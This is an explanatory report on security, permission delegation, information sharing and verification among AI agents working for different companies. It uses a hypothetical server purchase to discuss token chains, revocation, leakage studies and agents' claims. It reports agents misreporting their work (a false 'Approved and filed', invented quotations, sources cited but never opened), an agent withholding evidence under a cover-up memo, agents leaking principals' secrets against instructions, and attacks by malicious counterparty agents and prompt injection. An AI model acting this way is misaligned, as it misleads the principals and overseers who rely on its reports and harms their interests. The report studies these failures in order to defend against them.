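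For longer chains, OAuth has an extension called token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that sets technical standards for the internet, published in 2020 as RFC 8693. An agent sends its token to an authorisation server and gets back a new one for the next step, and the `act` fields can nest. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, illustrates this with a travel booking. In the server order, it could look like this:

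```json
{
  "sub": "purchasing-manager.buyer.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "freight-agent.freight.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "buying-agent.buyer.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The innermost name is the earliest. The manager authorised the buying agent, which passed the delivery to the freight agent, and the freight agent is now making the request.

Under RFC 8693, the earlier names in this record are for information only. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard does not define how to preserve or validate the path. The company that receives the token therefore has to trust the last issuer to have copied the names correctly.

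*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists three things the nested field lacks. The field does not record the limits that applied at each step, so the token above would not show that the buying agent had capped the delivery charge. It contains no signature from the delegating agent, so that agent could later deny having delegated. The process also never pauses to ask the user. The paper proposes an extra field with one record per step, each signed by the authorisation server and optionally by the delegating agent.

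### Tokens that an agent can narrow itself

Only the authorisation server can narrow an ordinary OAuth token, so an agent must go back to the server every time it delegates. Two other kinds of token let the holder add restrictions without asking anyone.

Macaroons, which date from 2014, use a chain of hashes to let each holder narrow a token's permissions but not widen them. The issuer computes a signature from the token's text and a secret key. To narrow the token, the holder adds a condition such as "delivery only", computes a new signature from that condition and the old signature, and passes on the token with only the new signature. The next agent can add more conditions, but it cannot remove the existing ones, because it would need the signature from before they were added, which it never received.

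To check a macaroon, a service must repeat the calculation with the issuer's secret key. This is fine inside one company, but Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that anyone who can check a macaroon can also forge one, so a buyer that shared its key with a seller would let the seller forge purchase approvals. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures like those on agent cards, so a company can check a token without being able to forge one. Each holder adds a signed block, which can contain rules about amounts and times.

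These formats enforce attenuation, the rule that an agent may narrow the authority it passes on but never widen it. If *A*ₙ is the set of everything the token permits after *n* steps, then at every step

*A*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₙ

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. It follows that the last agent in a chain can never have more authority than the first, however long the chain.

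Software has to check a delegated token's limits one field at a time. In AgentCap, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao require the token to keep the same action and resource as its parent. Its budget can be no larger and its expiry no later than the parent's, and it must allow fewer further delegations, so every chain eventually ends.

### The server order as a chain of tokens

Prakash built the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) to carry such chains through MCP and A2A. Whoever starts the task signs a first block that sets the permitted actions, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates adds its own block, which must include a reason. Under A2A, the chain travels with the task, and the agent card lists where to find the agent's identity.

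Suppose the buyer's purchasing system starts a chain at 9:00, and the freight company uses a local haulier to collect the servers.

| Signed by | Authority goes to | Permitted actions | Spending ceiling | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing system | Buyer's agent | Order servers, book delivery, reserve a loading slot | $20,000 | 9:50 | 2 |
| Buyer's agent | Freight agent | Book delivery, reserve a loading slot | $1,000 | 9:40 | 1 |
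| Freight agent | Haulier's agent | Reserve a loading slot | $0 | 9:30 | 0 |

When the haulier's agent asks the seller's warehouse for a slot, the warehouse system gets the buyer's public key from the buyer's web domain and checks all three signatures. It then checks that each block stays within the limits of the one before it, that the request fits the last block and that the time is before 9:30. Once it has the key, it can do this without contacting the buyer. If the haulier's agent tries to order a server, the check fails because the freight agent never had that permission to pass on. The check would also fail if the freight agent had given itself a ceiling of $1,500.

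The chain would not have prevented the overspending in the original server order. The $19,400 for the servers is below $20,000 and the $900 for delivery is below $1,000, so both payments pass, even though together they exceed the company's limit. Prakash says that AIP's budgets cap each token separately and that other software has to track the total.

The purchasing system could do this by subtracting each payment from what remains, but it must not approve two payments at once based on the same balance. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks budgets and forbidden combinations across a session. Its guarantee also assumes that it decides on one request at a time.

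### AIP's measurements

Prakash also ran the tests of AIP, on a single laptop. A simple token for one step took 0.049 milliseconds to check in the programming language Rust and 0.189 in Python. Each further delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five took less than a millisecond to check in either language. In ten runs where one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average of about 2.7 seconds. The tests didn't include the delays of a real network, but the added time is so small that speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid chained tokens.

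AIP also rejected all 600 attack attempts, which consisted of six kinds of attack repeated 100 times each. They included an expired token, a forged token and an agent that used a tool outside its scope. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. It didn't stop an agent that delegated too many times or one that gave no reason for delegating, because ordinary tokens have no rules about either. The result is good evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but weak evidence that it would stop attackers who look for something the rules do not cover.

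A more basic problem is that many services may not check tokens at all, in which case narrowing a token's permissions does not limit the agent. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic of about 2,000 MCP servers, none of which had authentication.

### What the IETF drafts leave open

The documents by Liu and colleagues, McGuinness, Prasad and colleagues, and Reece are all Internet-Drafts, which are proposals submitted to the IETF. None is an adopted standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and each version expires after six months. The April 2026 versions by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues have already expired. These drafts are useful mainly for showing what people working on the problem think is missing.

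According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets a company do all three of these things: check, on its own computers, a chain of narrowed permissions that began at another company and still identifies the original principal; find out when permissions are revoked; and produce records that can be pieced together afterwards.

Part of the difficulty comes at first contact, when the warehouse still has to find out whether the buyer's web domain belongs to a real company, as it does with a signed agent card. Reece argues that no protocol can remove this check, though two companies need to do it only once if each new key is signed with the old one.

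*A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026) compared two proposed mechanisms, one of them Rampalli's own, with Reece's requirements. It found that general methods such as public logs of keys were enough for lower-risk actions, but that consequential actions between companies with no shared history remained an open problem. A $20,000 order from an unknown buyer is probably one such action.

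Tokens can also be copied, and neither mechanism in Rampalli's comparison proves that the agent presenting a token is its rightful holder. Both rely on the connection between the two computers for that proof, and the connection can require the agent to sign with a private key. Without such a check, anyone who intercepts the freight agent's token can use it until it expires.

An agent may also have access that its token does not grant. Suppose the freight agent has a narrow token from the buyer but also an employee's login to the booking system. The token may pass every check while the agent makes the booking with the login. In Reece's account, a valid token then establishes what the agent presented but not what governed its action. The freight company can prevent this by removing the login, but the buyer cannot see whether it has.

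### When a limit changes during the negotiation

Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent relies on a permission that was genuine but has since changed. A buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. Partway through a negotiation that takes a few days, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above $10,000. Nothing was wrong from the seller's side, so the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

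In failure C6 of the A2-Failures catalogue, an agent acts on a permission, approval or policy outside the period when it is valid. Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend fixing this in both the rules of the exchange and the model. The rules seem the better place to start, because software can check every purchase order against a limit, while a model may skip the check.

The simplest fix is to make tokens expire sooner. Suppose the agent renews its token whenever it expires, each renewal picks up the current limit, and the manager is equally likely to change the limit at any moment. A revoked permission then keeps working for half the token's lifetime on average, and for the full lifetime at worst. The average is 12 hours with a 24-hour token and 5 minutes with a 10-minute token.

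The shorter token must be renewed 144 times a day instead of once. If the login service goes down for 15 minutes, every agent with a 10-minute token stops. A delegated token cannot outlive the token it came from, so the freight agent also needs a new one each time the buyer's agent does. AIP's first version relies on token lifetimes of under an hour and has no working revocation system. Even 5 minutes is a long time for agents that can close a deal in seconds.

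A live check confirms that a permission is still valid at the moment of use. Reid and colleagues recommend one before every privileged action, which would have caught the $20,000 mistake. Reece sees three drawbacks when a seller has to check with the buyer's server. The seller must wait for that server at every step, it cannot work when the server is down, and the buyer learns each time where its agent's authority was used. The seller could instead keep a local copy of the buyer's revocation list and refuse requests when the copy is too old. This brings back a delay before a revocation takes effect, but the seller chooses how long it is.

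The buyer can avoid most of these drawbacks in the server order. Both the agent and the limit belong to the buyer, so the agent can check with the buyer's purchasing system just before it commits. The system could then issue a one-minute token for that purchase, which the seller can verify without contacting anyone. AgentCap's example policy for a bank similarly uses a token that lasts 30 seconds and covers a single payment. Longer-lived tokens would still be adequate for asking prices and checking stock, where an outdated permission would do little harm.

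Two gaps remain even with a live check. The manager may change the limit a second after the agent commits, so the buyer needs a cancellation period that the seller has agreed to. A revocation also has to reach every agent further down the chain. Reid and colleagues describe cases where a company shuts down supervisor agents but the agents they started keep running. They recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving every agent a time limit. When an agent receives authority from two sources, cancelling the authority from one should not affect the authority from the other. Zhou and Zhang cite a system, VERA, that applies this rule.

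### When to ask a person

A person can notice things that no token contains, such as a $20,000 payment being twice what the company meant to spend. Reece proposes that a token could mark certain actions as needing human approval, and that no agent further down the delegation chain could remove the mark. Each approval would work only once, for one exact action, including the amount and the recipient. Two projects have reported building parts of this, but neither fully carries the mark along the chain.

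Approval is a useful check only if the person sees the relevant details. If the manager's screen shows "12 servers, $19,400" without the delivery charge, the manager will give genuine approval to an incorrect total. A cryptographic record can prove which text the system prepared for the manager, but not that the manager understood it. Reid and colleagues also warn that people who face many requests begin to approve them by reflex. It therefore makes sense to reserve approvals for large or irreversible commitments, where a mistake would do more harm than an hour's delay, and to leave routine steps to short tokens and automatic checks.

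### Permitted actions that do not serve the principal

Attenuation protects only the limits that are in the token. Failure D5 in the A2-Failures catalogue covers agents that drop, change or widen a condition when they delegate. Shekkizhar and colleagues give price ceilings, renewal caps and approval steps as examples. A token stops the freight agent from raising its $1,000 ceiling. But if the manager also wrote "only if the servers arrive by 1 March" and the buyer's agent leaves this out, the freight agent can book a truck for 10 March with a token that passes every check.

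D5 also covers conditions that an agent makes too narrow, which the subset rule allows. For example, the buyer's agent might needlessly ask for morning deliveries only, and the freight agent might then find no truck. A company can reduce both errors by putting dates and other firm conditions in token fields and by comparing the delegated task with the original instruction before sending it.

Even complete limits leave an agent many choices. Zhou and Zhang observe that users usually state a goal and let the agent choose the steps, so the person who grants permission often does not know what the agent will do with it. The buyer's agent would stay within its limit even if it paid $19,400 for servers that another seller offers for $15,000. Prakash and Reece both exclude misuse of legitimate authority from the scope of their work.

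AgentCap also requires the agent to declare a purpose with each request, and the gate checks that the policy allows that purpose for that tool. The model supplies the declaration, so it is not evidence of what the action is for. A stronger rule requires sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, to appear in a source the deployer trusts, such as the user's instructions. An account number that appears only in a document the agent read does not satisfy this rule.

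Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections of prompt-injection attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in either collection. They ran each test once, under policies they assumed were correct, and they did not test agents from separate companies with separate policies. The check on recipients can stop a payment to a stranger, but it cannot determine whether the company needed twelve servers or eight.

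## Sharing information without leaks or misunderstandings

A permission can stop the buyer's agent from opening a file, but once the agent has opened it, the model's output determines what gets repeated in each message. The agent can share too little or too much. If it does not tell the freight agent that the buyer's loading dock closes at 3 p.m., the truck may arrive at a locked gate. If it tells the seller's agent about the $20,000 limit, the buyer will probably pay more for the servers.

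Silence is not a safe default either. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), which tests how loyal agents are when they deal with a counterparty, counts refusing everything as a failure as serious as leaking. An agent that refuses everything never leaks, so it would score well on a test that measured only leaks.

### Decisive facts that stay unshared

Since 1985, psychologists have used the hidden-profile task to study how groups of people pool what they know. Each person receives some facts that everyone shares and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong option, so the group can find the right one only by pooling the facts that individuals hold. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) adapts the task to test language models. In one of its cases, four agents decide where people should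 take shelter.

| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and the hotels have supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and the town offers shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a massive fire is blocking the truck |
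| North Hill | A driveway and trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails and the school lacks privacy | Nothing |

North Hill looks worst on the facts all the agents share. But the water from the dam will flood the bridge, and the fire rules out the tunnel, so North Hill's driveway is the only route left. Each private fact seems minor by itself. Agent 1 has little reason to stress the height of the river, because only agent 2 knows about the dam. An agent therefore cannot reliably tell which facts are decisive from its own information alone.

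Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a newer experiment, from August. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each of its models. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent that held all the facts scored nearly 100 per cent, so the decisions were easy. The other models did worse than the 50 per cent expected from chance because the facts their agents had in common favoured the wrong option.

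All the agents in a group ran the same model from the same developer, so the result applies to independently built agents only by inference. A different model might notice a fact that the others overlook, or describe it in a way they misread. The agents also shared a goal, while a seller's agent may have a reason to withhold information.

Li and colleagues traced the failure to poor information sharing rather than poor reasoning. In 18 of their tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents were right 3.7 per cent of the time after an ordinary discussion. When each agent's first message automatically included all the information it had, accuracy rose to 92.6 per cent. Telling the agents to share everything worked much less well, bringing accuracy to only 47 per cent in a separate test on three tasks.

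A short procedure worked almost as well as full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 80 per cent, and two Gemini models improved by similar amounts. These models date from 2025, but the procedure addresses a weakness that most models in Anthropic's experiment still had.

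In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller decides which agent speaks next. After every message, each agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller checks for disagreement, repetition and a lack of new evidence, then makes a request, such as asking the agent that has spoken least for a fact that no agent has mentioned. Average accuracy across twelve models was 83 per cent with the best controller, compared with 26 per cent when agents spoke in a fixed order. The method also worked when every agent in a group ran a different model, although groups of weak models gained less. This is the closest evidence on mixed groups, but the agents still shared a goal and a controller.

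Both remedies would need changes to work for the server order. Full disclosure would reveal the buyer's spending limit and the seller's lowest price, and the companies would have to agree on who runs the controller. The buyer's agent can still apply the useful part by asking the other agents, "What could stop the servers arriving by 1 March?" They might mention a broken truck or a public holiday without revealing anyone's prices.

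### The same word with two meanings

Suppose the seller's agent does send the date. It writes "delivery date: 1 March", meaning the day the servers leave the warehouse. The buyer's agent reads it as the day they arrive. The journey takes three days, so the servers arrive on 4 March, although the seller has kept its promise as it understood it.

A shared message format does not prevent this misunderstanding, just as it did not with "price" in the original order. Software would reject "31 February", but it would accept either a dispatch date or an arrival date. The agents also have little reason to ask which date is meant, because the sentence makes sense either way.

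The problem exists inside companies too. VentureBeat's *When AI agents agree on the data but not what it means* (2026), an article sponsored by the business software company SAP, describes agents that draw different conclusions from the same figures. It attributes this to companies copying records into central databases without the policies and processes that gave them meaning. This explanation serves SAP's commercial interests, but it fits Eon's experience with "active customer".

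One solution is to write the definitions in a form that software can enforce. *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* recommends this for a company's own data and calls it "data contracts as code". The buyer and seller could replace "delivery date" with two required fields, `dispatch_date` and `arrival_date`, and name the place of arrival. International trade already has standard definitions in Incoterms, published by the International Chamber of Commerce. Agents that quote the same Incoterm agree on what counts as delivery. Under FCA, the seller delivers by handing the goods to the buyer's carrier. Under DAP, the seller delivers when the goods reach the named destination, ready for unloading.

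Definitions cover only the words that somebody expected to cause trouble. A read-back, in which one agent repeats the terms and the other confirms them, can catch some of the misunderstandings that definitions miss. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded an example in a negotiation over cloud services. Before filing the contract, the buyer's agent listed the start and end dates, the monthly commitment of $7,900 and the 12 per cent discount. It asked the seller's agent to report any difference, and the two filed copies matched.

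If the two agents mean different things by "delivery date" and the buyer's agent reads back "delivery date: 1 March", the seller's agent will confirm it and the misunderstanding will survive. The buyer's agent has to describe what will happen: "Twelve servers will be at our loading dock by 3 p.m. on 1 March, for $19,400 including delivery." The seller's agent would then have to correct both the date and the price. The buyer's agent must send this description before it commits, because correcting the terms afterwards leads to a dispute.

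### Missing replies and records that disagree

An agent can also be wrong about what information the other side has, or fail to use what it has received. In one customer-records run of the A2-Failures study, a coordinating agent obtained a legal approval that capped price increases on renewal at 7 per cent, but never passed the approval to the agent that kept the customer's record. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that nothing in the protocol ensures that a fact in a message reaches the records where it belongs.

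Some agents asked a peer to analyse documents that only the requesting agent had (failure G1 in the catalogue). Some peers replied that they did not have the documents. Others answered anyway, relying on assumptions from their own instructions without indicating it.

Lead agents also routinely filed their work before the agents they had contacted replied (G2). In a legal task, a lead agent wrote to two specialists, who then began writing to each other. The lead waited four times, then filed its memo. The specialist who held the key expert report then tried to send an assessment, but the exchange had closed. Early filing was more common in larger teams because more agents meant more open requests. The researchers point out that current systems give the lead no way to tell whether a peer is still working or stuck.

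In other runs, the finished document described material as unavailable when a listed peer had it (G3). An antitrust memo listed an expert report and a file of sales data as "not provided", but two peers held them and the lead had contacted neither. In a zoning case, the only other agent in the exchange had the missing extracts. An outsider can't tell a false "not provided" from a deliberate lie, so even an honest mistake can damage trust between companies.

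Sometimes two agents file records that disagree where the rules of the exchange require them to agree (G4). In a security scenario, the incident commander recorded the cause as a fault in a content network, while the forensic agent recorded it as a stolen access credential. Both records passed the format checks. The disagreement was deliberate, because the commander was following the researchers' cover-up memo and had withheld the log entry that would have settled the question. Records can also disagree by accident. In the server order, the seller's system might record eight servers and the buyer's twelve because the final message arrived after one of them had filed.

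A harness can prevent part of this by refusing to submit work while a request is open, unless the agent explains why it is not waiting. It can also require an agent that reports a missing document to name the agents it asked. The two companies' systems can compare their copies of an order and reject the deal if any field differs. These checks don't rely on the model's judgement, but they cannot catch a misunderstanding when the copies match, such as when the companies interpret the same "delivery date" differently.

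### Private details in ordinary messages

Agents also disclose things the task does not require. In failure C2 of the catalogue, an agent tells a counterparty something its principal would not have shared. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents pasted raw files into messages when a single fact would have been enough. For example, a marketing agent needed to tell a legal agent what a customer had consented to, but it also sent the private key to the customer's record. Buyers' agents routinely revealed their principals' private spending policies to sellers, no matter how the messages travelled.

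Some of these disclosures accompanied routine courtesies. When the seller's agent in a lease negotiation confirmed that it had filed the agreed terms, it included its private analysis, which gave the lowest price the seller would have accepted, $350,000. Its instructions expressly prohibited this disclosure. The deal was already done, but the buyer would know the figure if the two negotiated again. In a dispute over service credits, a vendor's agent revealed confidential findings to justify refusing part of the credit.

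*Loyal Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small model trained to protect its principal's interests. The model usually leaked secrets by over-explaining a legitimate point, and typically kept them by asking the other side a question, which moved the conversation on without a refusal. An agent can also keep a secret in conversation and then reveal it in a document. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* gives the example of a sales listing that says "willing to take $12k".

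*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) estimated the effect of such a sentence by repeating negotiations with one disclosing sentence added, which was possible because the counterparty followed fixed rules. When both versions ended in a deal and the agent had otherwise kept the secret, the added sentence lowered the principal's normalised surplus (its gain from the deal, on a common scale) by 0.30 to 0.32. The loss depends on how the fixed rules exploit what the counterparty learns, so it does not predict losses against real sellers. The agents disclosed the secret unprompted in up to 42 per cent of the ordinary runs.

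### How often agents leak

Estimates of how much private information agents leak vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In *AgentSocialBench*, Wang and Jiang (2026) gave eight models profiles of fictional users and counted the private items they revealed or hinted at. Without privacy instructions, agents working for different users leaked 14 to 29 per cent of these items to each other. Agents that worked for the same user but handled different parts of the user's life, such as health and social plans, leaked 40 to 67 per cent. Wang and Jiang suggest that agents are more careful when the boundary is explicit. If so, a boundary between companies may offer some protection, as long as the agent knows about it.

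The risk rises when the other agent is trying to extract information. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants arranging travel, housing or insurance for a user with a malicious service provider's agent. The malicious agent asked for private details and gave plausible reasons for needing them. These attempts succeeded in 37 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and more capable models tended to leak more. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the percentages may be out of date. But the attack needs no technical skill. For example, a seller's agent could ask for the buyer's budget "to recommend the right configuration".

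Companies that check only their agents' final output will miss much of the leakage. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found private data in the messages between agents in 68.8 per cent of runs, but in the final output in only 27.2 per cent. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's entire medical record, then produced a clean appointment confirmation. The percentages come from older models such as GPT-4o, working in a single system with a coordinator, not from exchanges between companies. In such exchanges, however, the messages between agents are what the other company receives.

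### Harmless answers that combine

Even careful agents can together give away a secret if each reveals a piece of it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes three agents that hold separate tables. One links customer numbers to names, another links the numbers to purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. Someone who questions all three can learn that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and has no diagnosed heart condition. They would likely conclude that John is worried about an undiagnosed one, although no agent revealed this.

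The researchers tested defences in 119 scenarios, some with a harmful question and some with a harmless one that also required combining answers.

| Defence | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions answered successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent reasons step by step before answering | As low as 31–39% for two of the models | 64–76% |
| Each agent also estimates what the questioner already knows and wants | 89–97% | 53–62% |
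| The agents share their records of past questions and vote, and any one of them can block an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The attacker received a correct plan for combining the answers, so the tests are closer to a worst case than to ordinary use. Voting offered the best balance, but it is hard to use across companies. Suppose a competitor asks the seller's agent how many servers it has just reserved and asks the freight agent which towns it will visit next week. To notice the pattern, the seller and the freight company would have to show each other what their customers and contacts ask, and those questions are also private. If the companies don't share them, each can only give less detailed answers to parties that have no order with it.

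### Keeping the details away from the model

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, but they can backfire or make agreement less likely. Wang and Jiang told agents how to replace a sensitive fact with a vaguer one, such as "some health considerations" for a cancer diagnosis. In some settings the agents then leaked more, because they raised subjects they would otherwise not have mentioned. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*, one set of strict loyalty instructions reduced breaches by a small model, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent.

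Withholding the information from the model is more reliable. A company can run a separate copy of its agent for each counterparty and give each copy only the files it needs. If the company asks two sellers for quotes, the copy that talks to the first seller never reads the second's price, so it cannot repeat it. Another program, which cannot message outsiders, compares the quotes. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) similarly argues that a personal agent that supports a user's mental health needs to know a lot, but probably should not be able to message the user's colleagues.

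Separate copies do not protect a secret that the agent needs to negotiate. The buyer's agent, for example, needs a rough budget. But the buyer could give it a target of $17,000, keep the $20,000 limit in the purchasing system and require approval for anything above the target. The agent could then leak only the target.

Placeholders suit details that the counterparty's systems need but the model does not have to reason about. For example, the model writes `[BANK_ACCOUNT]` in a payment form, and the harness inserts the number just before sending. Because the model never reads the number, it cannot repeat it elsewhere, whether in a careless explanation or in response to a prompt injection. The harness must also check the recipient. Otherwise, an attacker could get the model to send the placeholder to the wrong company, and the harness would fill in the number.

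Hylak doubts that rules in the harness can cover everything agents will discuss. A flatmate's agent should be able to ask whether Hylak has bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was, and both answers come from the same order history. He expects models to learn social norms and make this judgement themselves. The leakage measurements are a strong reason not to rely on that yet. Business partners also have a narrower range of legitimate questions than flatmates. The freight company could offer a tool that takes a date and a load and returns only "yes" or "no", so its agent never has to open the full schedule while dealing with a customer. Gomaa and colleagues point out that useful facts often sit in the same email as private ones, so someone still has to build such tools.

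A filter on outgoing messages can catch an exact figure, but it will miss many paraphrases and what an agent reveals through its choices. *AgentTell* (2026) studied agents that browse the web and found 1,383 sessions in which the agent noted that it would not share a private fact. In 56.7 per cent of them, its later choices revealed the fact anyway. One agent decided not to tell a new site which subscription its user had, and then opened the guide for that subscription. The buyer's agent could do the same by asking only about servers priced just under $20,000.

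Sometimes the other party needs assurance about a private fact. For instance, the seller may want to know that the buyer can pay but doesn't need to see its bank balance. With selective disclosure, the buyer's bank hashes each statement about the buyer together with a random number and signs the list of results. The buyer's agent reveals only the statement "can pay $20,000" and its random number. The seller repeats the calculation, finds the result on the signed list and learns nothing about the other statements. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a signed balance is above some amount without revealing the balance, even if the bank never wrote a statement about that amount.

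The amount chosen for a proof can leak information. If the buyer's agent proves that the buyer can pay $20,000, the seller may guess the buyer's spending limit. The agent should therefore prove either a round figure well above that limit or only the price already agreed. Proofs also cannot protect facts that the parties have to discuss in full, such as the specification of the servers. They show only what the bank signed, so the seller still has to decide whether to trust the bank.

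## Checking what another agent says

Suppose the buyer's agent receives this message: "We have twelve servers in stock. Pay a $2,000 deposit today to hold them." Before the agent acts, the buyer needs to know whether the seller sent it, whether the servers exist, and whether the seller has any right to tell the agent to pay.

| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Did the seller send the message? | A signature or a login |
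| Is the stock figure true? | Something other than the message, such as the seller's reservation system or a person at the warehouse |
| May the sender tell the agent to pay? | The buyer's own instructions and permissions |

A valid signature on a message, like one on an agent card, does not make the contents true. Even if the servers exist, the seller can only ask for a deposit, because the buyer decides what its agent may pay. A statement can also be true when nobody knows who sent it, so an unsigned warning that the warehouse has flooded would be worth checking by phone.

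Some agents distinguish between whether a statement is true and whether they have the authority to make it. In one of the A2-Failures runs, an engineer's agent needed a governance agent to approve a software release. It could have written the approval file itself, and everything in the file might have been accurate. It declined, explaining that "a sign-off is your instrument, not mine".

### Claims that nobody checked

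Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent reopened a document or queried a system again to check a peer's factual claim (failure V1 in the catalogue), though agents sometimes redid a peer's arithmetic. The tagging may have missed a few checks, but with so many runs, unprompted checking is probably rare at best.

One agent's mistake can stop a whole team. In one run, an agent wrongly said that it could not reach the web, and its peers believed it and gave up. In another, two agents without web access agreed that they had made "two independent checks" and could not find out who had won the 2026 football World Cup. They happened to be right, but agents with web access could have the same conversation and be wrong.

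In failure V2, an agent treats a peer's report of evidence as the evidence. One coordinator submitted its answer with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", although it had not opened any of them. The sources were real and the answer was correct, so a score for the finished work would not show that the coordinator had not checked the sources.

Agents also noticed contradictions and did nothing useful about them (V3). A shopper's agent tried to buy eight tents, but the merchant's agent said only two were available until a restock in 18 days. The shopper's agent pointed out that the warehouse's public shipping board listed a carton of the same tent. The merchant's agent refused to say how many tents it had, and the shopper's agent left without buying, although there were 40 in the warehouse.

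In failure V4, an agent has all the facts but doesn't draw the conclusion. One seller's agent raised the price of a software contract by $8,450 in return for better terms. It had estimated that those terms were worth between $6,550 and $10,350 to the customer, so the customer could have ended up $1,900 worse off. The agent sent the offer without comparing the price increase with its estimate.

Agents sometimes make false claims about their own work (C1). In a contract negotiation, a specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval where the record should have been. Another agent presented model-generated text as exact quotations from a website, and withdrew the claim only after a peer objected. A buyer can guard against such reports by asking for something it can look up elsewhere. For example, if the freight agent says it has booked a truck, it should supply a booking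 number that the buyer can enter in the freight company's system.

### Checks built into the procedure

Agents did check when the procedure required it. In one scenario, one agent trained a model and submitted it to another agent for release. The rules required the release agent to test the file and compare the resulting numbers. The first version failed by a wide margin. The release agent asked for a new one and said it would use different test points, so the trainer could not simply correct the old ones. Later versions matched exactly, and the release agent approved the model.

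The buyer could apply the same idea by having its purchasing system withhold payment until it finds a matching reservation in the seller's inventory system. This would catch a seller's agent that had misread the stock, but not a dishonest seller, who also controls the inventory system. To guard against dishonesty, the buyer could pay on delivery or ask an independent warehouse to confirm the stock.

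### One liar among four informants

An agent without such a procedure must decide for itself whom to believe. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. A Claude model made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted informants, called scouts, which each reported part of the truth. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the model that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one.

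The researchers compared the models with two simple strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, even when they conflict. "Learn who lies" ignores a scout once it has contradicted two others. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Newer models generally came closer to the result they would have achieved had they known who the liar was from the start.

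The server order is harder to check in one respect, because only the seller knows its stock and no other agent's report overlaps with its claim. The buyer has to look for related evidence elsewhere, for instance by asking the freight company whether the seller has booked a collection. A real seller may also lie selectively. If it lies only about its largest orders, it produces fewer contradictions than a scout that lies at a fixed rate.

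### Why general suspicion does not help

Telling agents to be more suspicious would protect them from some lies, but it would also make them ignore a truthful source that disagrees with everyone else. In the hidden-profile tasks, the group needed to listen to such a source. Anthropic therefore warns that raising or lowering agents' trust in all sources alike fixes one problem and worsens the other.

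Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this trade-off. Simulated users challenged models' answers, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. To separate good judgement from mere stubbornness, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of correct challenges that the model accepts, and *F* is the share of incorrect ones. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A model that accepts 84 per cent of correct challenges and 16 per cent of incorrect ones scores about 2. A model that accepts the same share of both scores 0, whatever that share is. Two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, while DeepSeek and three Ministral models stayed below 0.9.

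The researchers then told three of the models to change an answer only if the reason for changing it still held when they re-examined it. When users claimed authority, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 11 per cent of incorrect challenges, down from 97 per cent, but it also accepted only 38 per cent of correct ones, down from 99 per cent. GPT-6 Luna also accepted both kinds of challenge less often, and its *d*′ did not improve.

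Forceful wording did little to make the models give way, but citing a source they could not open had more effect. Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way, and made four of them worse at telling correct challenges from incorrect ones. A seller's agent might therefore persuade a buyer's agent by citing "inventory report 4417", which the buyer's agent cannot read. However, the challenges in this study came from users, and models may react differently to another party's agent.

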